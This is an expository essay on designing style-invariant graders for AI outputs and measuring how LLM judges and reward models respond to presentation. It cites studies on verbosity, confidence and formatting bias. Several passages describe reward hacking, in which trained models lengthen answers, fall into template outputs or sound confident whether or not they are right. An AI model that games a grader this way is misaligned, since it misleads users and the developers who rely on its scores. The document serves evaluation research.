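# Which tasks can be graded without regard to style, and what to do for the rest

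## What it means for a grade to ignore presentation

Developers grade AI outputs to compare models and, increasingly, to train them. A grade is style-invariant if it stays the same when only the presentation of the work changes. Many grades in current use are not style-invariant, and sometimes they change over trivial differences. Suppose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is A, and one model replies "A" while another replies "Option A is correct". A program that compares replies with the answer key character by character gives the first reply full marks and the second none. *MDK12-Bench* (2025), a collection of exam questions for AI models, lists this fault in its comparison of scoring methods.

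Replacing the program with a language model fixes this case, since a language model can recognise the two replies as equivalent, but it can also penalise style when told not to. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote answers to 20 essay questions, rewrote each in casual language while trying to keep the content fixed, and told two language models not to penalise informal English when grading. One model still gave the casual versions 1.90 points fewer out of ten on average.

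To state the condition exactly, treat an output as a pair. Its substance S consists of the properties that the grade should measure. Its presentation T is everything about the output that can change while S stays the same, such as wording, length, layout and tone. A grader J takes the pair and returns a score, and J is style-invariant if

J(S, T) = J(S, T′) for every T′ in a stated set of changes.

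In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this split to research ideas. They count the research problem, the proposed mechanism and the verifiable contributions as substance, and verbosity, rhetorical strength and expressed confidence as presentation. They restyle an idea and compute the difference between the scores of the two versions, which should stay close to zero if the grader ignores style.

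Strict equality is too demanding for a grader whose scores vary from run to run, so *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the expected score stay the same. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the condition further. It alters both answers in a pair in the same way and checks that the better one still ranks higher, because a change such as adding quotation marks around an answer preserves its meaning, but a reader could fairly call the result worse style. This test is convenient but fairly forgiving. A grader that adds a fixed bonus for polish will pass it when both answers are polished, but can still pick the worse answer when only that one is polished.

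What counts as substance depends on what the grade is for. A peer-review form, for example, may have separate scores for soundness and clarity. Rewriting a paper in muddled prose should lower its clarity score but not its soundness score. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) accept that clarity is a legitimate concern in a review, and ask only whether wording shifts judgments of scientific merit. Whoever designs a grader has to decide what counts as substance before asking whether the grade is invariant to presentation, and for some tasks the two are hard to separate.

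### Checkers, LLM judges, reward models and rubrics

A checker is a program that decides whether an output meets a stated condition. Examples include a test suite that runs submitted code and a proof checker that verifies each step of a formal proof. The exact statement of the condition is the specification. A checker doesn't judge how well an output is written, but it may still not be style-invariant. The exact-match program above is a checker, and it fails because its specification tests which characters the output contains when it should test which option was chosen.

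An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score outputs or to choose between them. The developer puts the question, the answer and some grading instructions into a template and reads a number off the reply. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, call this the dominant way to grade model outputs at scale. Its appeal is that it can attempt any task that someone can describe. Its weakness is that it reads S and T together, as one text. (Feldhus and colleagues study a different inconsistency: the same judge gives different scores when it must reply with a 1–5 rating and when it must reply "true" or "false". That concerns the format of the verdict, and it can occur when nobody has touched the work.)

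A reward model is a model trained to predict preferences, and developers use its scores to train other models. Its training data often consist of pairs of answers to a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. Training adjusts the scoring function r to make

σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

as large as possible, where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Nothing in this formula records why anyone preferred y_w. If longer answers won more often, length predicts the preference and r can come to depend on it. Wu and colleagues found a neat instance in the mathematics part of RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. There the preferred solution always gave its final answer in a typeset box and the rejected one always gave it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut ranking accuracy from over 95% to as little as 73%.

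A rubric is a list of separate criteria, often weighted, that a grader marks one by one. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a typical use in training, in which each query has its own criteria, an LLM judge marks eight sampled answers against them, and the marks become rewards. Rubrics can bring judges into close agreement. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), the answer under assessment explained 95.6% of the variance in scores and the choice of judge only 0.2%. This agreement doesn't show that the scores ignore style, because answers differ in presentation as well as substance, and the judges may share the same stylistic preferences.

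Human readers have this problem too. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowd workers, experts and language models rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

### Which changes the grade should ignore

Whether a grade meets the definition depends largely on what is in the "stated set of changes". In practice, the set is often written as an instruction to a rewriting model. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses one prompt that permits changes to word choice, sentence structure, formality and flow, but forbids any change to claims, numbers, arguments or conclusions. A separate prompt asks for about 50% more text through redundant phrasing and restatement. If a judge passes a test built on the first prompt, that is little evidence of how it will treat padding.

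Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, show how much the result can depend on which set of changes is tested. They took 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and had a language model rewrite each one to vary whether the English was typical of native or non-native writers and whether the manner was confident or hedged. Six LLM reviewers then scored the versions. None showed a statistically significant preference between native and non-native phrasing, but all six favoured confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version for 21.0% of the papers and only the hedged version for 2.8%. An audit that covered only native and non-native phrasing would have found no significant preference in any of these reviewers. Li and colleagues tested six kinds of rhetorical change and found similarly uneven effects, which were large for the framing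 of evidence and novelty and almost absent for fancier vocabulary.

The set can also include things outside the text of the answer. Four of the seven cues that Xu and colleagues test don't change the answer. One is a label that attributes it to a stronger or weaker model, and another is a note that 92% of reviewers found it helpful. *MARO* (2026), which evaluates a question-answering system for Korean policy reports, describes a judge that graded the same 100 answers twice, each time with a different record of the system's working attached. Five answers got different correctness scores. That is too few to rule out run-to-run variation, though all five scores moved in the same direction.

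Some of the changes in these sets are disputable. One of the cues in Xu and colleagues adds a plausible academic citation. This may be irrelevant to a grader of reasoning, but a grader of factual accuracy is right to mark it down if the reference does not exist, because it is then a false claim. The sample rewrites in Macharla Vasu and colleagues raise a similar doubt. The confident version says that papers with different styles "invariably differ" in content and quality, while the hedged version says they "tend also to differ". A strict reader would call those two different claims. Automated checks do suggest that the rewritten papers largely kept their content, so this doubt probably does not invalidate the result. Still, a report of invariance has to list the changes it covers and justify including them.

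### Sensitivity to substance

A grader that gives every output seven out of ten satisfies the definition for any set of changes, but it is worthless. So a grader must be sensitive to substance as well as invariant, meaning that it gives higher scores to work with better substance.

A grader can be largely unaffected by presentation and still fail to recognize better work. Ji and colleagues tested six judges, including OpenReviewer, a language model fine-tuned to review scientific papers. When they supplied a fixed list of papers from the field as background, restyling an idea changed OpenReviewer's scores by an average of only 0.078 points. This was the smallest shift among the six judges working without added help, so anyone choosing by style bias alone would have picked OpenReviewer. They also gave it pairs in which one version was plainly stronger: an enriched idea against a plain one,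 or a plain idea against one with its support removed or a logical flaw added. OpenReviewer scored the stronger version higher in 0.0% of these pairs.

The remedy is to test both properties, an approach older than LLM judges. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which adapted ideas from software testing to language systems, pairs an invariance test, where an edit should not change the prediction, with a directional test, where an edit should change it in a known way. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) combines the two. It starts from a correct answer and makes one version with a minimal error (a changed final number, or "==" flipped to "!=" in a program), one with a harmless prefix, and one with both. The error lowered the reward in every domain, and its effect was larger than the prefix's. This result is weaker than invariance, since the prefix still had some effect and a larger change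 of style might outweigh a small error. It may be enough for picking the better of two similar answers.

A grader can be largely insensitive to presentation and still respond to content. The scoring system studied in *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) barely reacted to spelling errors until more than 30% of characters were wrong, and it often gave off-topic responses the lowest possible score. Duplicated text generally lowered its scores. That is a response to presentation, but not one a writer could exploit by padding.

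A grade can be repeatable and still depend on presentation, as when a judge deducts two points for slang on every run. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that averaging repeated calls to a judge makes its score more stable but not more accurate.

### Three routes to an invariant grade

Where possible, the safest approach is to check a property without reading the prose. A test suite runs the code and compares results, so comments and variable names normally don't affect the grade. This kind of grader ignores presentation by design, and the remaining difficulty is writing a specification that captures what the developer wants. An LLM judge can imitate this by looking for one narrow thing. The judge in *How2Everything* (2026), which grades step-by-step instructions, looks only for failures serious enough to stop someone from reaching the goal. If the task is to make a terracotta pot as a gift,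 a different gift message does not count as a failure. But the judge still reads the text, so developers need to test whether presentation affects its grades.

Canonicalization converts outputs to a common form before grading. If this step reduces both "A" and "Option A is correct" to "A", the exact-match program treats them alike. The step is a function c with c(S, T) = c(S, T′), so any grader that receives only the result of c must be invariant to the changes that c removes. However, c may also drop or distort some of S.

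The remaining route leaves the work as it is and corrects the score for style. A developer can estimate how much length or formatting adds to a score and subtract it, or can instruct or retrain the grader to disregard them. *DynaCF* (2026), for instance, measures how far a reward model's preference moves after a rewrite neutralises formatting, verbosity or tone. This route suits work that no program can check, but it offers the weakest guarantee because it corrects only for the cues that somebody thought to include. Instructions alone give little protection, as Jadhav and colleagues showed with essay graders.

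### When the grade trains a model

When a grader only ranks finished work, a style bias puts some outputs in the wrong order. When the grader is used in training, the harm accumulates. The developer samples many outputs, scores them, and adjusts the model to make outputs like the high scorers more likely. Suppose the score is quality plus a small bonus for length. Among answers of equal quality, the longer ones always score higher, so the model learns to write longer answers, which is usually an easier way to raise its score than being right more often.

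*How2Everything* found that models trained against its judge without length control produced outputs up to 1.34 to 1.53 times as long as the reference instructions, with large apparent gains on the benchmark. A separate reward for staying near the reference length kept the outputs close to it. Length is easy to count, but *Right in the Right Way* (2026) warns that in story writing a model can also win more of a judge's comparisons by collapsing into a narrow set of high-scoring templates, which is harder to notice from the scores. To catch such changes, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) tracks features such as length, formatting and emoji use, both in its preference data and in the model's outputs at successive stages of training.

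OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward for style gave ChatGPT a habit its developers had not intended. The reward was meant to encourage the playful manner of an optional "Nerdy" personality, but in 76.2% of the datasets the developers audited, it also tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs to the same problem without those words. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Mentions also rose at nearly the same relative rate in samples without the Nerdy prompt, and some outputs with creature words ended up in the data for later training. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its coding tool needed a written instruction to limit the mentions.

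## Deciding whether presentation can be separated from what is graded

OpenAI wanted its "Nerdy" reward to encourage a playful manner, so no grader could have awarded it without considering the wording. In other tasks, presentation is easier to separate from what is graded. Developers can often tell which kind of task they have before building anything by asking what the user wanted and how to check whether the user got it.

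### Three questions to ask first

Can success be defined without referring to the output's wording? Is there a procedure that decides whether the output succeeded, without anyone having to be persuaded? Could a careful editor reword the output without any loss to the user?

The answer to all three questions is yes for a completed sudoku grid and close to no for a letter of condolence. For the sudoku, success means that every row, column and box contains each digit once, a short program can check this, and the typeface doesn't matter.

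Many tasks fall in between. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a novel diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli". Success is easy to define, since the diet works if people who follow it become healthier. Rewording the instruction would not make the diet less useful to the user. A trial could test the diet, but it would take years. Until the results are in, a grader can only read the case for the diet and decide whether it is convincing, which gives a well-written argument an advantage over a badly written one.

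It helps to ask the questions about one property of the output at a time, since the answers may differ for its facts and its tone. A "no" can have different causes. The user may have asked for the presentation itself, the presentation may carry information the user needs, or the grader may have no access to the substance except through the text. Better tools can fix only the lack of access, so it is worth identifying the cause before spending money on them.

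### When the user asked for the presentation itself

Poetry is the standard example of work whose presentation can't be separated from its content. In *The Heresy of Paraphrase*, a chapter of a 1947 book, the literary critic Cleanth Brooks compared the structure of a poem to that of a ballet or a musical composition. He argued that a true poem is an experience, while a paraphrase only makes a statement about one. On this view, a prose summary gives something other than the poem's content.

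Currie and Frascaroli (2021), in *Poetry and the Possibility of Paraphrase*, think this view conflates two claims. They accept that no single paraphrase can express everything a poem means, but they doubt that there is any part of the meaning that no paraphrase can express. One of their examples is a line by T. S. Eliot about three white leopards sitting under a juniper tree. Readers assume that there are exactly three leopards and that they are above ground. A paraphrase could spell this out, but "exactly three" would make a reader wonder why there might have been four. So although each part of the meaning can be paraphrased, stating all of it at once creates suggestions that aren't in the poem.

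They hold this view tentatively, and it depends on treating the images and feelings that a poem provokes as aids to working out its meaning. Someone who counts them as part of the meaning will side with Brooks.

The designer of a grader doesn't need to settle this dispute, because both sides agree that a paraphrase can't replace the poem. Currie and Frascaroli explain this by comparing the poet to an archer. People admire the archer for hitting the target from a distance with a bow, and wouldn't admire someone who walked up and pushed the arrow in by hand. Likewise, a poem is an achievement in choosing words, so choosing different words is a different achievement, even if they convey the same meaning.

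In the definition's notation, almost everything about a poem belongs to S, the substance. T contains only the typeface and perhaps the chatbot's "Here is your poem". A grade can and should stay the same when these change, but that guarantees very little.

A practical test is whether the user would accept a bare statement of the same content. Someone who asked for train times will accept them in any legible form, but someone who asked for a letter to a bereaved colleague will not accept a memo saying that the sender regrets the death and can cover the colleague's shifts. Even so, parts of the letter pass all three questions. A grader can check, without judging the tone, that the letter correctly names the person who died and does not invent a shared memory.

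The test also guards against the opposite mistake of treating good writing as part of every task. For example, warmth is not part of the task when a company only wants to know whether a refund is due. A company that wants warm replies to customers can grade warmth, preferably under its own heading.

### When presentation carries information

Sometimes the user wants facts or a recommendation, and the wording is part of the evidence. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) explains how listeners work out what a speaker implies without stating it. Grice supposed that speakers normally try to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Clarity falls under what he called manner, which is how something is said: whether it is obscure, ambiguous, long-winded or out of order.

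His example is a concert review. Instead of writing that Miss X sang "Home sweet home", the reviewer writes that she "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score" of the song. The two sentences report nearly the same event, but a reader of the longer one will conclude that the singing was dreadful, since there is no other obvious reason to avoid the word "sang". An editor who shortened the sentence would delete the reviewer's verdict.

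Grice treated implications that depend on manner as an exception. Most depend on what the speaker says or conspicuously leaves out, so they survive rewording. In another of his examples, a teacher recommends a pupil for a philosophy job by praising only his English and his attendance. The reader infers that the pupil is no good at philosophy, and would do so however the teacher phrased the two compliments. This is reassuring for anyone who tests graders with paired rewrites, because a rewrite that keeps every claim and adds none will usually keep the implications too. Rewrites that pad or compress the text, or replace a plain word with a roundabout one, are more likely to change them.

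Later theorists have disputed parts of this account. Allott (2018), in *Conversational implicature*, notes that relevance theory, a rival approach, replaces all of Grice's maxims with a single principle, and that none of the typical properties of implied meaning, including survival under rewording, is a fail-safe test for it. Some relevance theorists also hold that context adjusts the meaning of almost every word. A diner who calls a steak "raw" means that it is too undercooked to eat, and they hold that no phrase captures the adjusted meaning exactly. If they are right, no paired rewrite is ever exact. Currie and Frascaroli point out that this would be true of ordinary speech as well as poetry, and people manage to restate things to each other every day. So it is more useful to ask whether a rewrite changes anything that bears on the user's decision.

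The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman held that a rational person must make the same decision when given equivalent descriptions of the options. Style-invariance requires the same of a grader. People often break this rule, for example by preferring ground beef described as "75% lean" to beef described as "25% fat". Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, reply that this may not be a mistake. Two logically equivalent descriptions can still give a listener different information, because the listener also learns which one the speaker chose.

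Their argument takes two lines. Let C be some fact that matters to the choice, and let 'A' and 'B' be the two descriptions open to the speaker. If speakers use 'A' more often when C holds, so that

P('A' | C) > P('A' | not-C),

then it follows by Bayes' rule that

P(C | 'A') > P(C | 'B').

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all research teams are strong, and that people quote the success rate for 80% of strong teams and 40% of weak ones, and the failure rate for the rest. A listener should then put the chance that a team is strong at two-thirds after hearing a success rate and one-quarter after hearing a failure rate, even if both rates describe the same record.

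Speakers seem to choose their descriptions in this way. Sher and McKenzie had people roll a six-sided die six times and describe the outcome. When black came up three times, 83% reported the number of black rolls if black was the rarer colour on the die, but only 36% did if it was the more common one. People tend to mention whatever turned up more than they expected. In another experiment, participants read about either an outstanding or an incompetent research team with the same success rate, and were much more likely to quote that rate for the outstanding team. Listeners also pick up on these habits. Given one full and one empty glass, people asked to produce "a half-empty cup" were more likely to pour from the full glass and hand over the one they had poured from than people asked for "a half-full cup".

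The evidence for this effect is good for descriptions of a single proportion. Sher and McKenzie say they do not know whether it matters much for choices between a certain outcome and a gamble. Fisher, in *Meaning and framing*, questions the assumption that the extra information lies outside the meaning of the sentence. If it is part of the meaning, "75% lean" and "25% fat" differ in substance, and a grader that treats them differently isn't responding to style.

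Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, study sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math," which makes boys the standard of comparison. In two experiments with 1,593 people, those who were better at detecting this kind of hint were also more likely to judge the group used as the standard more able, which supports the view that framing effects come from understanding language well. But some readers discounted the hint. In the first experiment, participants read a report of equal test scores and then said which gender was naturally more skilled. Among those who did not cite the comparison sentences as an influence, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard and 35% when girls were. Among those who did cite them, the figures were 51% and 29%.

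The hint in this case was unsupported, since the report described equal performance. A fact-checker would pass both versions of the sentence, so the grader's designer has to decide whether a true sentence with a misleading slant deserves full marks.

Stated confidence is probably the most important case for AI outputs. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested six LLM reviewers, and all of them favoured confident papers over hedged ones. That preference is sensible if confident authors are right more often, but in this experiment a language model had set the tone without regard to each paper's merits, so the tone carried no information about them. Training a model against such a grader also makes tone uninformative, because the model learns to sound sure whether or not it is right.

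A designer should ask whether a feature of the presentation varies with something the user needs to know, and whether it will still do so once graders reward it. If the information matters, the designer can ask for it outright, for example as a stated probability or a ranked list of risks. A grader can then treat it as part of the substance and compare it with what happened. This won't capture every useful emphasis, because nobody can list in advance everything a good adviser might stress.

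### When the grader can reach the substance only through the text

A grader may also depend on presentation because it has only the text to go on. A judge that can't run a program has to grade it by how the code looks, and one that can't look up a claim may go by how specific and assured it sounds. Assurance then affects the grade, even though the user didn't ask for it and it may give them no information.

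One way to recognise this situation is to ask whether grading would become trivial if the grader were given the truth. If so, the grader lacked only access to it. Wei describes how work done in advance can provide that access. With an answer key, checking the final answer to a competition mathematics problem is trivial. Reading code for errors is tedious, but test cases with ample coverage make any solution quick to check.

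Access can also be partial. Wei's example is the request "Name a Dutch soccer player". A list of famous Dutch players is enough to grade many answers, but it may omit a correct one. If the grader judges unlisted names by its own impression, presentation can affect the grades of only those answers. Time can limit access too. As Wei observes, checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay, so a grader with limited time will check some statements and accept the rest unchecked.

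Tools also need something definite to check. A comment on the online essay *My AI Model Delta Compared to Christiano* contrasts two hard problems. The first is counting the ways to make a logical formula true. This can take impractically long, but the method is easy to describe: try every assignment and count those that work. The second is finding the best fridge for a particular buyer, judged by that buyer's long-term values. Nobody can write down the procedure for that. A faster computer helps with the first problem but does little for the second, and a lot of advice is more like the second. For such work, better tools may narrow the gap without closing it, which makes supervision much harder.

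No tool removes the other two causes. Even a perfect tool for grading poems would have to take their wording into account. A grader who knew every fact about a medical treatment would still have to consider what a patient, who doesn't know those facts, will infer from "a 20% mortality rate".

### Why easy checking does not guarantee invariance

It is tempting to treat all this as a question of how easy the work is to verify. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

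- everyone agrees what a good solution is;
- checking takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the result of the check correlates closely with quality;
- solutions can be ranked from better to worse.

None of these concerns presentation, and a task can score well on either measure and badly on the other. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, but the grade depends only on the digits. A trial of the bison diet would take years, but its result wouldn't depend on how well the proposal was written.

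The reverse also happens. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website works properly. But a layperson who spends a minute on the site sees its design along with its functions, and a handsome page with a faulty payment system might pass. A limit of 100 words is about as verifiable as a condition can be, yet rewording an answer can push it over the limit. (The limit is then part of the substance, because the user asked for it. The set of changes that the grade should ignore has shrunk to those that keep the answer short enough.)

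The requirement that checks correlate with quality comes closest to invariance, but it isn't enough, because scores can correlate closely with quality and still include a small bonus for length that makes a trained model wordier. A developer therefore needs both verifiability, to make training practical, and invariance, to stop the model from raising its score just by writing differently.

### Sorting a bug fix and its explanation

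Most real outputs have some properties that a program can check and others that only a reader can judge. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will come with a checklist of properties that language models have verified, such as accurate facts, consistent logic, a novel central idea and readable prose. Cunningham sees this as an extension of how mathematicians use proof checkers and programmers use unit tests. But unlike a proof checker, a language model checking the logic also reads the surrounding prose, so polished writing may influence its judgment. Listing the properties separately still helps, because the developer can then choose a different method for each.

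Suppose a calendar program puts appointments on the wrong day after 29 February. A coding model returns one changed line and a paragraph of explanation, which attributes the bug to the leap-year calculation, describes the fix as safe, and ends with a note that users must convert their saved calendars first.

Tests can check whether appointments now fall on the right day, and the grader should run them without seeing the paragraph. Whether the change has broken anything else is also a question about behaviour, but the grader has no access to behaviour that no test covers, so more tests would help. How easy the new line is to maintain depends partly on naming and layout, and maintainers may reject code that passes every test.

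The explanation needs sorting too. The claim about the cause is factual, and the grader can check it by restoring the old line and seeing whether the error returns, and only in leap years. The word "safe" expresses confidence, and a busy programmer will use it to decide how closely to review the change. A developer can't tell from a single fix whether the word was justified, but can count how often "safe" fixes broke something over many fixes. The warning about saved calendars is true wherever it appears, but its position matters to the user because it may reach the reader too late at the end of the paragraph. If the team asked for explanations that a newcomer could follow, clarity is part of the request, and a newcomer is the right person to judge it.

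A judge who gives a fix and its explanation a single combined score could let a clear explanation make up for a fix that doesn't work. Requiring the fix to pass the tests before anyone grades the explanation prevents this.

### Where common tasks fall

The table lists answers to the same questions for six common tasks. The answers become less favourable from top to bottom, which fits the evidence that style bias increases from mathematics to essays.

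| Task | Can someone state success without mentioning the words? | Does a procedure decide it without persuasion? | What might the user lose through rewording? | Why the grade may still depend on presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | Yes: the answer agrees with the key | Yes, once a program can pick out the answer | Nothing | The program may not recognise a correct answer in an unusual form |
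| Proofs | Yes: every step follows | Yes for formal proofs; informal ones need a reader | Nothing in correctness, perhaps some ease of understanding | Without a formal version, the grader has only the prose |
| Code | Yes, for what the program does | Yes, as far as the tests reach | Nothing in behaviour, perhaps some ease of maintenance | Tests leave gaps, and maintainers want readable code |
| Factual claims | Yes: the claim is true | Often, given sources and time | Little, if the claim and its stated certainty stay the same | The grader may lack sources, and framing and confidence carry information |
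| Essays | In part: facts and logic, but not clarity or force | For some of the facts, but not for overall quality | Often a good deal | All three causes apply |
| Advice | In part: it helped this person, by their own values | Rarely: results come late and the person's aims may be unclear | Order, emphasis and stated confidence, and sometimes a considerate tone | Mostly missing access and information in the wording; tone counts where the user wants it |

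## Measuring how far a grader responds to presentation

Measuring how much a particular grader responds to presentation takes an experiment. The usual one compares the grader's scores on paired rewrites, which are two versions of one output that should differ only in presentation. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the grader is responding to presentation.

Comparing the scores of existing well-written and badly written papers doesn't isolate a grader's response to style because, as Macharla Vasu and colleagues point out, papers that differ in style also differ in content and quality. A grader that prefers the polished ones may be right. Scoring a single paper before and after a rewrite takes more work but avoids this problem, provided the rewrite doesn't change the content. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, automated this kind of test for LLM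 judges and used it to measure 12 possible biases.

### The procedure

1. Collect outputs like those the grader will see in use, including weak and mistaken ones.
2. Rewrite each output to change one feature of its presentation, such as length, layout or confidence.
3. Check that the substance stayed the same and that the intended feature did change. Discard the pairs that fail.
4. Have the grader score both versions, more than once, under the instructions it will have in use.
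5. Make further pairs in which the substance does differ, and check that the better version scores higher.

The rewrites can come from fixed rules or from a language model. Rules are predictable. Those in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) altered only spelling and punctuation, and never added, removed or reordered content words. But nobody can write a rule that makes an essay sound confident, so developers use a language model for changes like that and lose the guarantee that the meaning survives. Wu and colleagues, who included model-written paraphrases in their tests of reward models, had only some small-scale manual checks that it did.

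Skipping the check in step 3 can ruin the experiment. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a set of test pairs in Turkish and English, each with a factual answer and an invented one. A limit on output length had cut one model's invented answers down to a few words, without raising any error. The damaged pairs produced a 32-point effect across the two languages. The effect was statistically robust, but significance tests only rule out chance, not faults in the materials.

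It also helps to check that the rewritten text has the intended style, as Macharla Vasu and colleagues did. Otherwise, a result of "no effect" may only mean that the rewriter changed very little. The checker shouldn't know the scores, since it is tempting to find fault with pairs that gave awkward results.

Step 4 calls for repeated scoring because an LLM judge may give the same text different scores on different runs. A shift of 0.3 points after a rewrite means little if the scores for an unaltered text vary by as much. When the judge chooses between two answers, their order matters too. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) showed four judges each pair of summaries in both orders and made them pick a winner. The most consistent judge chose the same position both times in 24% of pairs, and the least consistent did so in 53%. In those pairs,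 the order decided which summary won. So if a rewrite appears to reverse 30% of a judge's verdicts, the first question is how many would have changed without the rewrite.

Soumik's *Judging the Judges*, which compares ways to reduce bias in LLM judges, illustrates step 5. Some of its pairs set an answer against a longer version of itself, to test whether judges like length for its own sake. Others set a complete answer against a truncated one, so that the longer answer is better. All five judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of the truncated pairs. Without those pairs, a judge that always preferred the shorter answer might have seemed resistant to padding.

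It helps to report shifts in ratings, changed decisions and agreement with human readers separately, as *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) does. For instance, a uniform penalty can lower every rating without changing any decision.

### Casual answers in mathematics, programming and essays

Jadhav and colleagues found the essay penalties in a larger experiment, which is a simple example of the method. They compiled 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, Python programming and argumentative essay writing, and wrote a good answer to each in standard academic English. Each answer also had three reworded versions: one with grammar and spelling errors, one in casual language, and one in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. One casual mathematics answer begins "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides".

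Two open models, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, scored all 240 answers from 1 to 10. Both took points off the essays despite their instructions to ignore style:

| Change to the essay | Average points lost, LLaMA | Average points lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Casual language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, most of the differences were close to zero. Only one of the 12 combinations of model, subject and rewording showed a statistically significant difference, which was that Qwen scored mathematics answers 0.40 points lower when they had non-native phrasing.

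The largest penalty for casual rewriting looks more like a flat deduction for sounding casual than a result of damage to the essays' arguments. The average loss was 1.90 points, 4.25 times the standard deviation of the losses. Since the scores were whole numbers, at least 16 of the 20 essays must have lost exactly two points. Damage to the arguments would probably have varied more from essay to essay.

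The near-zero results are harder to interpret. Both models gave near-perfect scores to most of the mathematics answers, whatever the wording, and their scores had almost no correlation with the scores the researchers had assigned. None of the pairs included a wrong answer, so a grader that gave everything 10 out of 10 would have passed this part of the test.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which studies how earlier scores influence a judge, shows one way to check whether the top of the scale is distorting a result. It relates the size of each shift to the distance between the original score and the top of a five-point scale, then looks separately at scores that were not near the top. Those still fell by 0.227 points on average, so closeness to the top couldn't explain the whole shift. In the mathematics experiment, the top of the scale may have hidden a penalty. Adding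 formal and casual versions of flawed answers that deserve a 5 or a 6 would show whether it did.

The programming result is slightly better supported, because the models' scores on programming did correlate with the researchers' (at about 0.48). But Moon, Hwang and colleagues found in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* that superficial differences in code, such as variable names, comments and formatting, systematically affect the LLM judges that assess it. These features may affect a judge of code more than slang does. Twenty questions and three rewordings are not enough to conclude that LLM judges of code ignore presentation.

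There is also some doubt about what the essay scores were supposed to measure. Teachers usually grade essays partly on the writing. These models were told not to, but their scale described a 10 as perfectly correct and complete, and it isn't obvious what would make an opinion essay "correct". A grader may then fall back on how well the essay reads, so a clearer rubric might shrink the penalty. Anyone who used the current instructions would still mark casual writers down.

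Both models date from 2024, and the evidence on stronger judges is mixed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that stronger judges show less position and verbosity bias, but still some. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 biases and found that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet was highly susceptible to several. But *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 across all its judges when they compared answers under a single rubric. Soumik's test of padded answers found preferences in opposite directions, with Llama and two Gemini models preferring the longer version and Claude Sonnet 4 preferring the shorter one. A developer therefore has to measure the size of the effect for a new grader.

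### Three measures in SciStyleBench

Ji and colleagues designed their benchmark, SciStyleBench, to include pairs that differ in substance. It contains 600 research ideas taken from machine-learning conference papers, each in 15 versions. Five versions should change only the style, by making the idea wordier, grander or more confident, or by stressing its novelty or its practical uses. Three change the substance. The enriched version adds information, the hollow one keeps the persuasive tone but removes the support, and the flawed one introduces a gap in the logic. Other versions combine these changes, such as a flawed idea stated with great confidence. For comparison, a plain version strips out the rhetoric and a paraphrase rewords the original.

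Judges score every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. The Style Bias Index then measures how much a type of restyling p moves the scores. Writing J for the judge's score and I for the idea, it is

SBI(p) = average of | (J(I_p) − J(I_plain)) − (J(I_para) − J(I_plain)) |,

where the average runs over ideas and over the five qualities. Lower is better. The score of the plain version appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels and leaves

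SBI(p) = average of | J(I_p) − J(I_para) |.

Ji and colleagues call the plain version the neutral reference, but its score doesn't affect the index, which is the average distance between the restyled idea and the paraphrase. This comparison is still sensible because the same language model wrote both.

The absolute value causes more trouble. It hides whether the judge rewarded the style or punished it, and it turns random variation into apparent bias. Suppose a judge ignores style completely, but its scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of half a point. If the variation follows a normal distribution, two independent scores will differ by about 1.13 × 0.5 = 0.56 points on average. Ji and colleagues report an index of 0.566 for judges working without help. Their judges may well have been steadier than my imaginary one

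, and scoring the same paraphrase twice would show how much of the index is noise.

The index also includes clarity, which can legitimately change with the wording and moved the most, by 1.185 points. If the five qualities count equally, the other four moved by an average of about 0.41 points.

The second measure, the Substance Recognition Rate, uses pairs (a, b) in which a has the stronger substance, such as an enriched idea and a plain one:

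SRR = (number of pairs with J(a) > J(b)) / (number of pairs).

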